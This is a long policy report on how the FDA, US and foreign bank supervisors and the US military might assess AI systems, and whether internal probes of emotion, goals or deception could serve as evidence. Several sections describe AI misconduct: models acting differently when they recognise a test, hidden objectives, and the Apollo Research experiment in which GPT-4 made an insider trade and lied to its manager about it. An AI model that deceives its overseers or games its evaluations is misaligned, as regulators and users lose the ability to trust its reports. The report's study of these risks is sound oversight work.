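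A model with a goal-like representation can do well in a test because doing well serves the goal. For example, a hospital model might steer towards getting forms approved. In testing, the surest way to get a form approved is to fill it in correctly, so the model looks diligent. The difference between its goal and the hospital's appears only on a busy ward, where a plausible but wrong form would also be approved. The model can pass the test without recognising it or deceiving anyone, because the two goals led to the same behaviour in every case the testers tried.

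Behaviour is therefore weaker evidence about goals than about emotions, so a reliable internal reading of a goal would be more useful, though also much harder to obtain. Researchers could generate thousands of stories about fear and check that a vector responded to them, but nobody has a collection of models whose objectives arose naturally in training and are known, which is what they would need to calibrate a probe for goals.

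Until somebody does, the most useful internal reading for an official may be the one for evaluation awareness, because it helps show how far to trust the other tests. An army could ask its supplier in what share of tests the model internally treated the situation as a test, and how its behaviour changed when the prompt said it was being tested. It could also ask whether the auditors had access to the weights and training data. If the supplier can't answer, the army has little basis for ruling out a hidden objective. It can still limit what the system may do without a person's approval, which reduces the harm from such an objective even if nobody finds it.

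## The FDA discussion paper on examining medical AI as doctors are examined

A hospital will get better answers to such questions from its supplier if a regulator asks the same questions. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices, including some kinds of software. The number of AI devices it has authorised reached 1,250 during 2025, according to Medical Device Network. Most do a fixed job, such as marking suspicious areas on a scan. Generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, is harder to assess because one product may have to answer almost anything a patient types.

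On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Its main idea is to assess these devices roughly as doctors are assessed, with an examination, a period of observed practice and continuing checks. The paper has no legal force. The FDA states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The paper leaves open whether the agency would need new powers to act on these ideas. It lists 26 questions, and the FDA took comments until 19 October.

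### Too many inputs to sample

Regulators have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports that the FDA is considering a different approach for generative devices because their inputs and outputs vary so widely that sampling them may be impractical. Medical schools have the same problem and do not examine students on every case they might meet.

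The size of the range is only part of the difficulty. A poll of 1,000 people is about as precise for a large country as for a city. Likewise, 300 tests without a failure limit the plausible failure rate to 1% however many inputs are possible, provided the tests are a random sample of real use. Before release, though, there is no real use to sample. Each message in a conversation also depends on the model's last reply, so a fixed list of test messages can't represent real conversations. And even a perfect sample of ordinary size would probably miss a failure that is rare but deadly. An examination leaves these problems in place and also assumes that a candidate who does well on the sampled tasks will do well on related ones.

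### Two axes of risk

The FDA sketches risk on a grid. One axis is how independently the software acts. It may give information without recommending anything, direct the user towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The other is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, and advising someone with chest pain whether to seek emergency care ranks high, although in both cases the software only gives information. When the software acts without supervision, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

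The FDA would disregard disclaimers, since adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. It would also consider whole conversations, because a chat that starts with general information can drift into instructions. It would count sending everyone to the emergency department as a harm, as well as sending too few people.

In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz compares the grid with the usual method for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. As the software becomes more independent, fewer people stand between an error and the patient. The risk therefore has three factors:

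risk = P(error) × P(error reaches the patient | error) × severity

The activity axis concerns the second factor and the consequences axis the third. Neither measures how often the device makes errors, which evidence about an inner state could help to estimate. A troubling reading of a triage model's inner state would therefore not change the model's position on the grid. But the importance of the reading would depend on that position, because the same rise in P(error) adds far more risk to an unsupervised stroke system than to a tool that suggests skin creams.

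Business groups and lawyers have asked for clearer boundaries. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but warns that companies will design products around the category lines if a small difference in how a product is described brings a much heavier regulatory burden. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA has not specified how much evidence each part of the grid would require. The FDA also has not settled which functions count as medical devices, so a hospital can't tell from the discussion paper whether such rules would cover its note-taking tool.

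### Benchmarks, then the clinic

A device would face two kinds of assessment before it went on sale. The first, benchmarking, is large-scale testing outside the clinic. Innolitics lists ten elements, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Examples of what the tests would probe |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, resisting false reassurance, keeping to its role under emotional manipulation, admitting uncertainty |
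| Clinical proficiency | Knowing current guidelines, asking follow-up questions, calculating doses, communicating with empathy |
| Generalisability | Giving consistent answers across repeated runs, paraphrases and long conversations; serving people with different dialects and levels of literacy |
| Agentic skills (only for devices that carry out multi-step tasks) | Planning safely, noticing when a tool has failed, stopping for a person before an irreversible step |

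Several of these elements match weaknesses that researchers have already found by varying how patients write. A device that gave frightened patients worse advice, or gave in to pressure by the fifth message, should do badly on such tests, so evaluators could find the problem without examining its activations.

The second kind of assessment, clinical confirmation, would check the device under more realistic conditions. The options include running it on past patients' data, having it talk to actors who play patients, and asking clinicians to judge its work on real cases. Another option is shadow deployment, in which the device handles live cases but the people giving care do not see its outputs. The most demanding option is a prospective study, which follows new patients and may be a randomised trial. The amount of evidence required would depend on the risk, and some devices would not need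 a prospective study.

The FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of clinicians or a median clinician. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA also asks whether to assess the clinician and the device as a team, and whether to compare the device with the care that patients would otherwise receive, which may come after a long wait or not at all.

In shadow deployment, the model has few clues that it is being assessed because the inputs are real, whereas an actor's symptoms may seem contrived. But shadow deployment can't show how a conversation would develop, because the patient never sees the model's reply. A chatbot for patients would therefore need both shadow deployment and tests with actors, who can answer it. If it handled the actors' opening messages much better than similar messages from real patients, assessors would have reason to suspect that it had recognised the actors.

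The FDA would also allow a language model to grade the answers, provided it was independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model. This independence would guard against a conflict of interest, but not against mistakes shared by the grader and the model being tested.

### Monitoring and master files

After release, the maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for drift, a decline in performance as patients, data or the model change. The FDA asks whether such monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before release. Innolitics is enthusiastic because a study before release covers one version and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Its clients would also save money. Lenz recalls that earlier FDA guidance allowed a similar approach,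 but says the agency has been reluctant to use it in practice.

Monitoring is complicated because many device makers build on another company's foundation model, a general-purpose model that its developer can update at any time. The FDA would assess the finished device, including its instructions, safeguards and interface, but the device maker may know little about the model inside. The paper therefore suggests voluntary master files, confidential descriptions that model developers would give the FDA and device makers could refer to without seeing. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this with a gel capsule manufacturer that will show its recipe to the regulator but not to drug companies.

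According to Innolitics, a file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different patient groups, safeguards, and a commitment to give notice of updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) stresses that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

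### Where internal evidence could enter

None of the ten benchmark elements concerns a model's internals. The summaries by WSGR, Covington and Innolitics mention no role for activations, emotion-like patterns or hidden objectives. In the paper, the FDA cites two studies that describe generative AI as too broad, adaptive and opaque for the present rules. But those studies recommend assessment modelled on medical training and licensing, and do not propose looking inside the model.

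Developers could still submit internal evidence through parts of the scheme that are already set out. A master file is the natural place, because the developer has the model's weights and the device maker usually doesn't. An entry might describe an internal pattern that precedes cutting corners, how researchers found it, and how much steering changed the model's behaviour. It might also give the share of safety tests that the model internally treated as tests, a kind of measurement Anthropic has already published.

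The first obstacle is that a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on the system prompt. Each device maker writes its own, so a reading from the foundation model alone may not hold for the finished device, and the developer would have to repeat the measurement on the device as the hospital will use it. The second is that the files are voluntary. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and they have the least incentive to disclose readings that would worry an official.

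A reading of a model's internal states could also help the FDA choose its tests. Suppose a developer found that a pattern resembling desperation made its model more likely to cheat when it kept failing at a task. The benchmark could then include a form that requires a laboratory result nobody has recorded. A device would pass if it left the field blank and explained why, and fail if it invented a result. The FDA could use this test without deciding whether the pattern was actual desperation.

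### Responses to the paper

By early November the FDA had received more than 500 comments, which RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, says offer competing advice. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to hold developers responsible for how the devices perform. They argue that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools, Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. Developers are especially well placed to collect internal evidence, which a hospital using a closed model cannot collect.

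Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over a device that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. U.S. states license doctors without the FDA's involvement. A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that comments on the paper would inform future guidance. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

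### What European law requires

The European Union already has binding rules. Its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires most software that informs diagnosis or treatment to have clinical evidence, a certificate from an independent assessor and a plan for surveillance after release. The AI Act of 2024 classes AI in devices that need this outside assessment as high-risk and adds further duties. Makers must manage risks, document the system, keep logs, make human oversight possible, meet standards of accuracy and robustness, and monitor the product in use.

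The AI Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the start date for these duties for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028, and EU governments and the European Parliament have both since backed 2 August 2028.

Neither law requires evidence from a model's activations. But the AI Act requires makers to analyse "known and reasonably foreseeable risks", which could include a published finding that an internal pattern makes a model more likely to cheat. A maker that used the model would then have to address the finding in its risk file, even if only to show that its own product did not behave that way.

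The EU also goes further than the FDA on foundation models. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required most developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the companies that build on those models. The documentation must describe the model's architecture, intended tasks and training data, but it need not include internal readings.

### The argument for verified performance

The FDA's scheme would allow people to trust a device based on its performance, even if nobody understood how it worked. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous position paper from May 2026, defends that approach. It accepts that looking inside a model can reveal failures and improve tests, but calls it a fallacy to make such understanding the decisive condition for using the model. It argues that people don't need this understanding if they can check the outputs independently, and that it isn't enough if nobody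 monitors the system or answers for its mistakes.

One of the argument's two grounds is that AI's abilities are uneven, even across similar tasks. In a field experiment, AI helped consultants with many kinds of work, but those who used it on one complex management problem were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer. Permission should therefore cover a particular use, not a model in general.

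The other ground is that societies have long trusted experts without knowing how their minds work. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without a theory of the surgeon's cognition, relying instead on evidence of competence in a defined role, records of results, liability for malpractice and a procedure for withdrawing permission. On this argument, demanding an account of a model's mechanism would be a different standard for a different question, rather than a stricter version of this practice.

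From these grounds the paper derives six conditions. The table applies them to a hospital and gives the paper's own ratings of how well US medicine meets them:

| Condition | What the hospital would need | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Defined scope | Permission for this particular use | High |
| Independent checking | A way to tell whether outputs are right | High |
| Monitoring | Detection of failures and drift after release | Low |
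| Accountability | A named party who is responsible | High |
| Contestability | A way for patients to get reasons and appeal | Medium |
| Revocation | Triggers for withdrawal, set in advance | Medium |

A high score on one condition can't make up for a failure on another. If v₁ to v₆ are each 1 when the system meets the condition and 0 when it doesn't, the overall result is

V = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

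and a single zero blocks the system. An excellent benchmark score would not save a triage tool that nobody monitored.

The position is weakest on hidden objectives. *The Open-Box Fallacy* concedes that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect them, and that internal evidence is necessary where it is the only reliable signal. But none of the six conditions mentions internal evidence, so a device could satisfy all six without any, even where the paper's own reasoning makes it necessary. A natural fix would be to count independent checking as failed when the claim is that something is absent and outputs alone can't show that it is.

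The paper replies that understanding does not bring control, and cites the 53-point gap in the triage study, but that figure overstates the difference. The reply also does not answer the point, because an official who learns that a device probably has a hidden objective can refuse to authorise it without knowing how to repair it.

### The older debate about opaque medicine

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that it is still unclear how lithium steadies mood. Other treatments were supported by plausible theories of how they worked but later proved useless or harmful. London concluded that when medical knowledge of causes is this incomplete, careful evidence that an AI system is accurate should count for more than an explanation of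 how it works.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam took the argument further in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They examined tools meant to explain individual decisions, such as heat maps highlighting the part of an X-ray that most influenced a model. A bright patch over the lung doesn't show whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia, the edge of the heart or some texture that means nothing to a doctor. The doctor has to guess, and will tend to assume the model used the same features a doctor would have. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended thorough validation instead, and warned against requiring explanations for clinical use.

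Their criticism also applies to emotion vectors. A label such as "desperate" can lead people to make the same kind of guess as the bright patch does. But the critics still considered explanation methods useful for developing and auditing models, where researchers can test a suspicion over many cases. Most proposed uses of probes are of this kind.

An accurate medical model can still have a dangerous flaw, as shown by a case from the 1990s that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. Researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler model, whose rules people could read, had learned from the same data that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern arose because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive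 care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Relying on this pattern to decide whom to send home could have killed patients with asthma.

Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error, because the pattern was true of those records. The researchers held back the neural network because they had found the faulty rule inside a different model, and the network might have learned the same rule and others they had not thought of. The case is compatible with London's argument, because the proper test of accuracy would have been a trial of the new policy of sending patients home. But a trial would have put patients at risk to discover an error that the researchers found by reading a list of rules.

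### How far the comparison with doctors holds

An examiner who passes a medical student relies on a lot of knowledge about people. Someone who can explain how to adjust insulin can almost certainly also read a chart, remember what the patient said a minute ago and notice that a dose is a hundred times too high, so the exam doesn't need to cover these skills. Examiners also have decades of records of how candidates later performed as doctors.

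What an exam result is worth depends on how closely the skills it tests go with the skills it leaves out. Let x be a candidate's exam score and y the same candidate's performance on untested tasks, both measured in standard deviations from the average candidate. If the two have a correlation ρ and follow normal distributions, then

expected y = ρx, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²)

A candidate who scores one standard deviation above average has about a 9% chance of being below average on the untested tasks if ρ is 0.8, and about a 38% chance if ρ is 0.3. These correlations are hypothetical, but they show how the same score could be good evidence about a doctor and poor evidence about a model.

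Some evidence suggests that the link is weaker for models. In Gourabathina and colleagues' study, rewording a case affected the models' decisions more than the doctors'. In *MedRoundsQA*, models did much worse when they had to interview the patient instead of reading the full record. A medical student who knew the answer from the record might also do worse in an interview, but an examiner would have some idea how much worse.

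The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It wants the FDA to test the specific tasks a device is meant to perform and report where it is unreliable. The Chamber represents companies that would pay for broader tests, but the criticism is sound. The FDA's generalisability tests partly address it by checking paraphrases, dialects and long conversations, though they can cover only the variations that somebody thought to include.

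The comparison also leaves out some ways in which models are easier to examine than doctors. An examiner can give a model the same case a thousand times, then change one word and give it again, which no doctor would tolerate. Every copy of a model is identical, so a result applies to all of them, but a hidden flaw would also appear in every hospital using the model.

Hospitals don't inspect a surgeon's neurons because nobody could learn anything useful from them, not because hospitals have decided that such evidence would be irrelevant if it existed. Institutions do look for evidence about a person's state of mind when the stakes are high enough, as the US military does with staff who work with nuclear weapons. The surgeon analogy shows that society can manage without internal evidence, but not that it should ignore such evidence when it has it.

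### Whether monitoring can catch what examinations miss

Defenders of verified performance can fairly reply that medicine also monitors what doctors do after their examinations and removes those who prove dangerous. A regulator could withdraw a model from every hospital in a day. If the exam is a poor guide to some untested skill, monitoring will reveal the weakness even if no one foresaw it.

How well this works depends on the chance, q, that monitoring detects any one dangerous answer. If detections are independent, the average number of dangerous answers up to and including the first one detected is 1/q. Suppose a hospital's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month, one of which is dangerous, and clinicians review 200 at random. Then q is 2%. Even if the clinicians recognise every dangerous answer they read, the chatbot will have given an average of 50 dangerous answers by the time they find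 one. That will take about four years, unless a patient or doctor reports the problem first.

Pooling the reviews of 100 such hospitals would shorten the wait to about two weeks, but the average number of dangerous answers would still be 50. To reduce that number, reviewers have to read more answers or choose them better. If an internal alarm picked the 200 answers and caught half of the dangerous ones, the average would fall to two. If it caught only a tenth, the average would be ten. Ordinary methods, such as a second model that reads the answers, might do as well, so a hospital should compare them with the alarm.

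Regulators also have to ensure that the monitoring happens. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a 2024 review by Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues of the FDA approval documents for 692 AI devices. The documents for only 62 devices (9%) included a prospective study for surveillance after release. Makers may monitor their devices without mentioning it in those documents, so the share of devices that are monitored could be higher. Few if any of these devices were generative, and a device that does one fixed task may need less monitoring. Still, regulators who justified weaker examinations by promising stronger monitoring would be relying on the part of the system with the poorest record.

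*The Open-Box Fallacy* accepts that, under its rule, missing surveillance would block authorisation however accurate the device is. Basing authorisation on performance would therefore require much more evidence than is documented for most approved devices. If the FDA accepts greater uncertainty before release, it could grant temporary authorisation that lapses unless the maker produces monitoring results on time.

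## US bank rules on model risk

US bank supervisors have long asked for more than a good track record from the mathematical models banks use to price loans, value assets and detect fraud, because a model can predict well for years before it fails. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017.

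SR 11-7 divided model validation into three parts. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers and markets change. Outcomes analysis compares its outputs with what later happened, for example predicted defaults with actual ones. Both resemble what the FDA is considering for medical devices. The remaining part, conceptual soundness, concerns whether the model's design and assumptions are justified, however well its outputs have matched events. If internal evidence has a place in bank supervision, it is most likely in assessing conceptual soundness.

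### A credit model that is right for a temporary reason

Suppose that 5,000 of a bank's borrowers live in a town with a large shipyard. The jobs there are steady, so only 2% of these borrowers default each year, compared with 6% elsewhere. The bank's credit model has no data on employers, but it does have ZIP codes, and it learns that this one means low risk. The bank has lent each borrower $10,000, or $50 million in all, and loses 60% of the money when someone defaults. Its expected annual loss is

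chance of default × share lost × amount lent = 0.02 × 0.6 × $50 million = $600,000

Outcomes analysis would find nothing wrong. The model predicts 100 defaults a year, and chance alone would typically move the actual number by about ten. Testing the model on borrowers left out of its training data wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the same pattern holds for them. But if the shipyard closes and the default rate rises to 12%, the annual loss becomes $3.6 million.

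Monitoring would reveal the change fairly soon, since about 150 borrowers would default in three months instead of 25. But the bank would already have lent the money by then.

A validator assessing conceptual soundness would ask why the ZIP code predicts repayment and what could make it stop doing so. The validator could detect the model's reliance on the ZIP code with a behavioural test, by changing the ZIP code on an application and watching the score. No test of the model would reveal that the town depends on one employer, but a validator who knows this from other sources can estimate a risk that has never appeared in the results. If the yard has a 5% chance of closing next year, that risk adds about $150,000 to the expected loss (0.05 × $3 million). The bank might then limit its lending in the town.

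A simple credit score may have 20 inputs, and a validator can vary each of them in turn. A language model that reads a whole loan file could respond to anything in it, including the applicant's spelling. Evidence from inside the model could help the validator decide what to vary.

US lenders also have a legal reason to know what drives a decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, for which a ZIP code can be a proxy. It also entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons, which a bank can't provide by showing that its model is accurate on average.

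### The April 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is the same document that the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. It keeps all three parts of validation. It also keeps "effective challenge", which means critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get a model changed. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, describes a general move towards flexibility:

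| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods, broadly defined | Complex quantitative methods, but not simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Size of bank | No threshold at first; the FDIC later used $1 billion in assets | Most relevant above $30 billion in assets |
| Legal status | Non-binding, but tied to "supervisory expectations" | Explicitly non-binding |
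| Models from vendors | Obtain evidence of how the vendor developed the model; validate it independently | Develop an understanding of the model; monitor it and analyse outcomes |
| Generative AI | Predates it | Excluded |

Banks below the $30 billion figure may also find the guidance relevant if they rely heavily on complex models. The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

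The new text on conceptual soundness is unusually relevant to internal evidence. It states that evaluating the theory behind some models may be impractical for a validator, and offers "interpretability measures" and comparisons with other models as alternatives. In banking, interpretability usually means estimating how much each input contributed to a score, but the wording does not rule out evidence from activations.

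But SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore mentions interpretability for conventional credit models but does not cover the language models in which researchers have found affect-like and goal-like representations. If a bank replaced a conventional neural network with a language model that gave the same credit scores, the guidance would no longer cover the system, even though the borrowers and possible losses would be the same.

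There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. Outcomes analysis suits a model that forecasts defaults, because the bank can later count the defaults. An agent that negotiates with customers may make no forecast to check. Rushed guidance could also commit banks to tests that soon become useless. But the exclusion leaves bankers to work out the hard questions themselves, as American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains.

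Excluded systems are still subject to supervision. The Federal Reserve says in the same footnote that a bank's general risk management and governance should determine the controls on any tool the guidance doesn't cover. So a bank that let an untested language model approve loans could not cite the exclusion as a defense.

The agencies also promised to ask for public comments. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a request for information would come "in the near future" and cover model risk in general and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's July analysis, still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have published it by early December, so its questions are unknown. They asked about AI once before, in 2021, when the FDIC and four other agencies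 sought views on governance, controls and the difficulties of managing AI. In a new request, the agencies could usefully ask whether banks can obtain internal evidence from the companies that develop their models.

### What examiners ask in the meantime

Examiners have started asking about AI without waiting for new guidance. They began raising it during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites a June Reuters report. By October, three leading US regulators wanted to know whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, can now draw on a set of questions and risk tiers described in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting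 AI* (Pape, 2026).

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, covers generative and agentic systems in more detail. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies that the government previously called artificial intelligence, not machines that surpass humans. The framework helps examiners evaluate banks' use of these systems but sets no new expectations for the banks.

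Unlike SR 26-2, the OCC framework bases the level of control on what could go wrong and how much authority the system has, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability, autonomy, reversibility and the effect on customers among the factors used to classify a system. The framework also suggests monitoring for rare events that could do serious harm, as well as for average performance. A bank would most need internal evidence for these rare failures, since they leave few outcomes to analyse.

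Federal agencies decided to keep agentic AI outside their guidance, but state attorneys general have asked Congress for stronger rules (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

### Britain and Singapore

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied model risk principles since May 2024. Their definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so a language model's written assessment of a borrower could count. The American definition requires "quantitative estimates", which would leave out many uses of language models even without the explicit exclusion.

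In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and then act to make them more likely. The committee described this as a possibility and did not report observing it. In this report's terms, such a model would have a goal-like representation. Outcomes analysis could miss the problem, because a trading model with this goal could have excellent returns.

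The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI systems and assess each one by its potential impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. More important systems would need stronger controls, including on explainability and human oversight. The proposal avoids the gap in the American guidance, but explainability here mainly means being able to account for a system's outputs, which a bank could do without measuring any activations.

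### The simulated insider trader

A 2023 experiment shows the kind of misconduct a bank might have to detect. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, described it in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. They had GPT-4 manage investments for an imaginary firm. The model could look up market information, trade shares, send messages to its manager, and reason in a scratchpad it was told was private.

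The researchers put the model under pressure. Its manager said the firm was doing badly and needed better results. The model's search for promising trades failed, and a colleague forecast a weak market. Another employee then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of trading on inside information.

GPT-4 made the trade in about three-quarters of the runs. When it did, it hid the real reason from its manager about nine times in ten, usually by citing market trends. When the manager then asked whether it had known about the merger, it lied again about nine times in ten. Multiplying these rates (0.75 × 0.9 × 0.9) suggests that roughly 60% of runs included an illegal trade and two lies about it. Reducing the pressure made the trade less common, and prohibiting insider trading in the model's instructions made it much rarer.

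These rates describe an old model in one artificial situation, so a bank can't use them to estimate how often a current system would do the same. Researchers at the Bank of Italy later ran a related test in *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), where models played the head of a financial firm that could misuse customers' money to pay its debts. The models differed widely in how likely they were to do so.

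Scheurer and colleagues found the misconduct by comparing the tip with the trade, the scratchpad and the message to the manager, without measuring any activations. A bank keeps most of the same records and already searches them for suspicious trades by human staff. It could catch an AI trader the same way, provided the tip reached the model through a channel the bank records.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Apollo Research, later looked for evidence inside the model, using a version of the simulation with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. This simulation was one of the settings behind the 95% to 99% detection rates that Seth and Sankarapu cite in support of deception probes. However, the researchers had set the 1% false alarm rate using ordinary conversations unrelated to deception. Honest messages about mergers and confidential information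 might trigger more false alarms, so a bank would have to measure the rate on its own traders' messages. The researchers considered the probes promising but not yet good enough for a robust defence.

### What a validator would need

Internal evidence could count towards conceptual soundness, because it can show that a model's good results depend on something that may not last or that the law forbids. SR 26-2 already accepts interpretability measures for the models it covers, and a bank could voluntarily apply the same principle to a language model. But before relying on such evidence, a validator would need access to the model, a measure that works, and a way to connect the measure to losses.

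Like a hospital, a bank that uses a closed commercial model depends on the developer for access. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but still considers it sound practice to understand a vendor model's conceptual soundness, which is hard to do from outputs alone. The revision no longer asks banks to obtain evidence of how vendors developed their models, which weakened one of the few means of getting that evidence. Confidential files like those the FDA has suggested could help, as could the agencies' proposed new guidance on third-party risk. The agencies extended the public comment period on that guidance in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

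Several of a bank's tools may run on the same foundation model. SR 26-2 advises banks to consider risks that could affect several models at once, such as shared data or assumptions. A flaw in the foundation model could appear in all of the tools. A single measurement of that model could therefore matter to every team that uses it, though each team would have to repeat the measurement with its own prompts.

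*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, gives some idea of what a useful measure would look like. They had language models screen job applicants and found that adding realistic details about the employer produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates between racial groups or between men and women. They then found the internal directions that represented race and gender and neutralised them, which usually reduced the differences to below 1% and always to below 2.5%.

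That is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it connects an internal pattern to the decisions a regulator cares about. A bank could try the same method on loan applications, but it would have to check that the intervention hadn't made the model worse at judging who would repay. Behavioural testing would still be essential, since Karvonen and Marks found the bias by comparing the models' decisions and showed the repair worked in the same way.

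The connection to losses is the hardest requirement for something like a deception reading. Let N be the number of times a year that an AI trader receives inside information, f the chance that it trades on it, and L the cost of each such trade in fines and other damage. Then

expected annual loss = N × f × L

Suppose N is 2 and L is $5 million. Behavioural tests suggest that f is 1%, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year. Having a compliance officer approve every trade would not be worthwhile on these grounds alone if it cost $200,000 a year. But if an internal reading justified raising the estimate of f to 5%, the expected loss would be $500,000, and approval would be worthwhile if it prevented at least 40% of the illegal trades. If the trader received inside information only once in ten years, the same reading would raise the expected loss from $5,000 to $25,000 a year, and the bank would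 have no reason to change its decision.

A bank can estimate N from its compliance records and L from past penalties. Nobody can yet say how much a deception reading should change f for a particular trading system. To find out, researchers would have to measure the reading in many versions of the system and see how well it predicted misconduct that ordinary tests had missed.

Until they do, a validator can record the reading as an unresolved limitation. There is a precedent in SR 26-2's advice on models that a bank urgently needs and uses before finishing validation. It recommends telling the people who rely on the model about its limitations, and considering limits on its use or closer monitoring. For an AI trader with an unexplained deception reading, the bank could cap the size of its trades and block it from trading in companies the bank holds confidential information about.

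## US military rules for testing weapons and screening people

The US military tries to find faults in a weapon before it enters service, because nobody can undo the harm if it attacks the wrong people. For autonomous weapons, the military relies on performance tests and the approval of senior officials. It also considers the mental condition of people who handle nuclear weapons, even if their conduct has been faultless.

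### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense sets out its main rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find and rank potential targets first.

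The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the previous version did not require a "human in the loop", and the 2023 version doesn't either. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has no agreed definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.

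Under the testing rules, engineers must verify that the weapon's hardware and software meet their specification, and validate that the specification suits the job. Testers must then show that the weapon works in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour, and repeat the relevant tests when the system changes.

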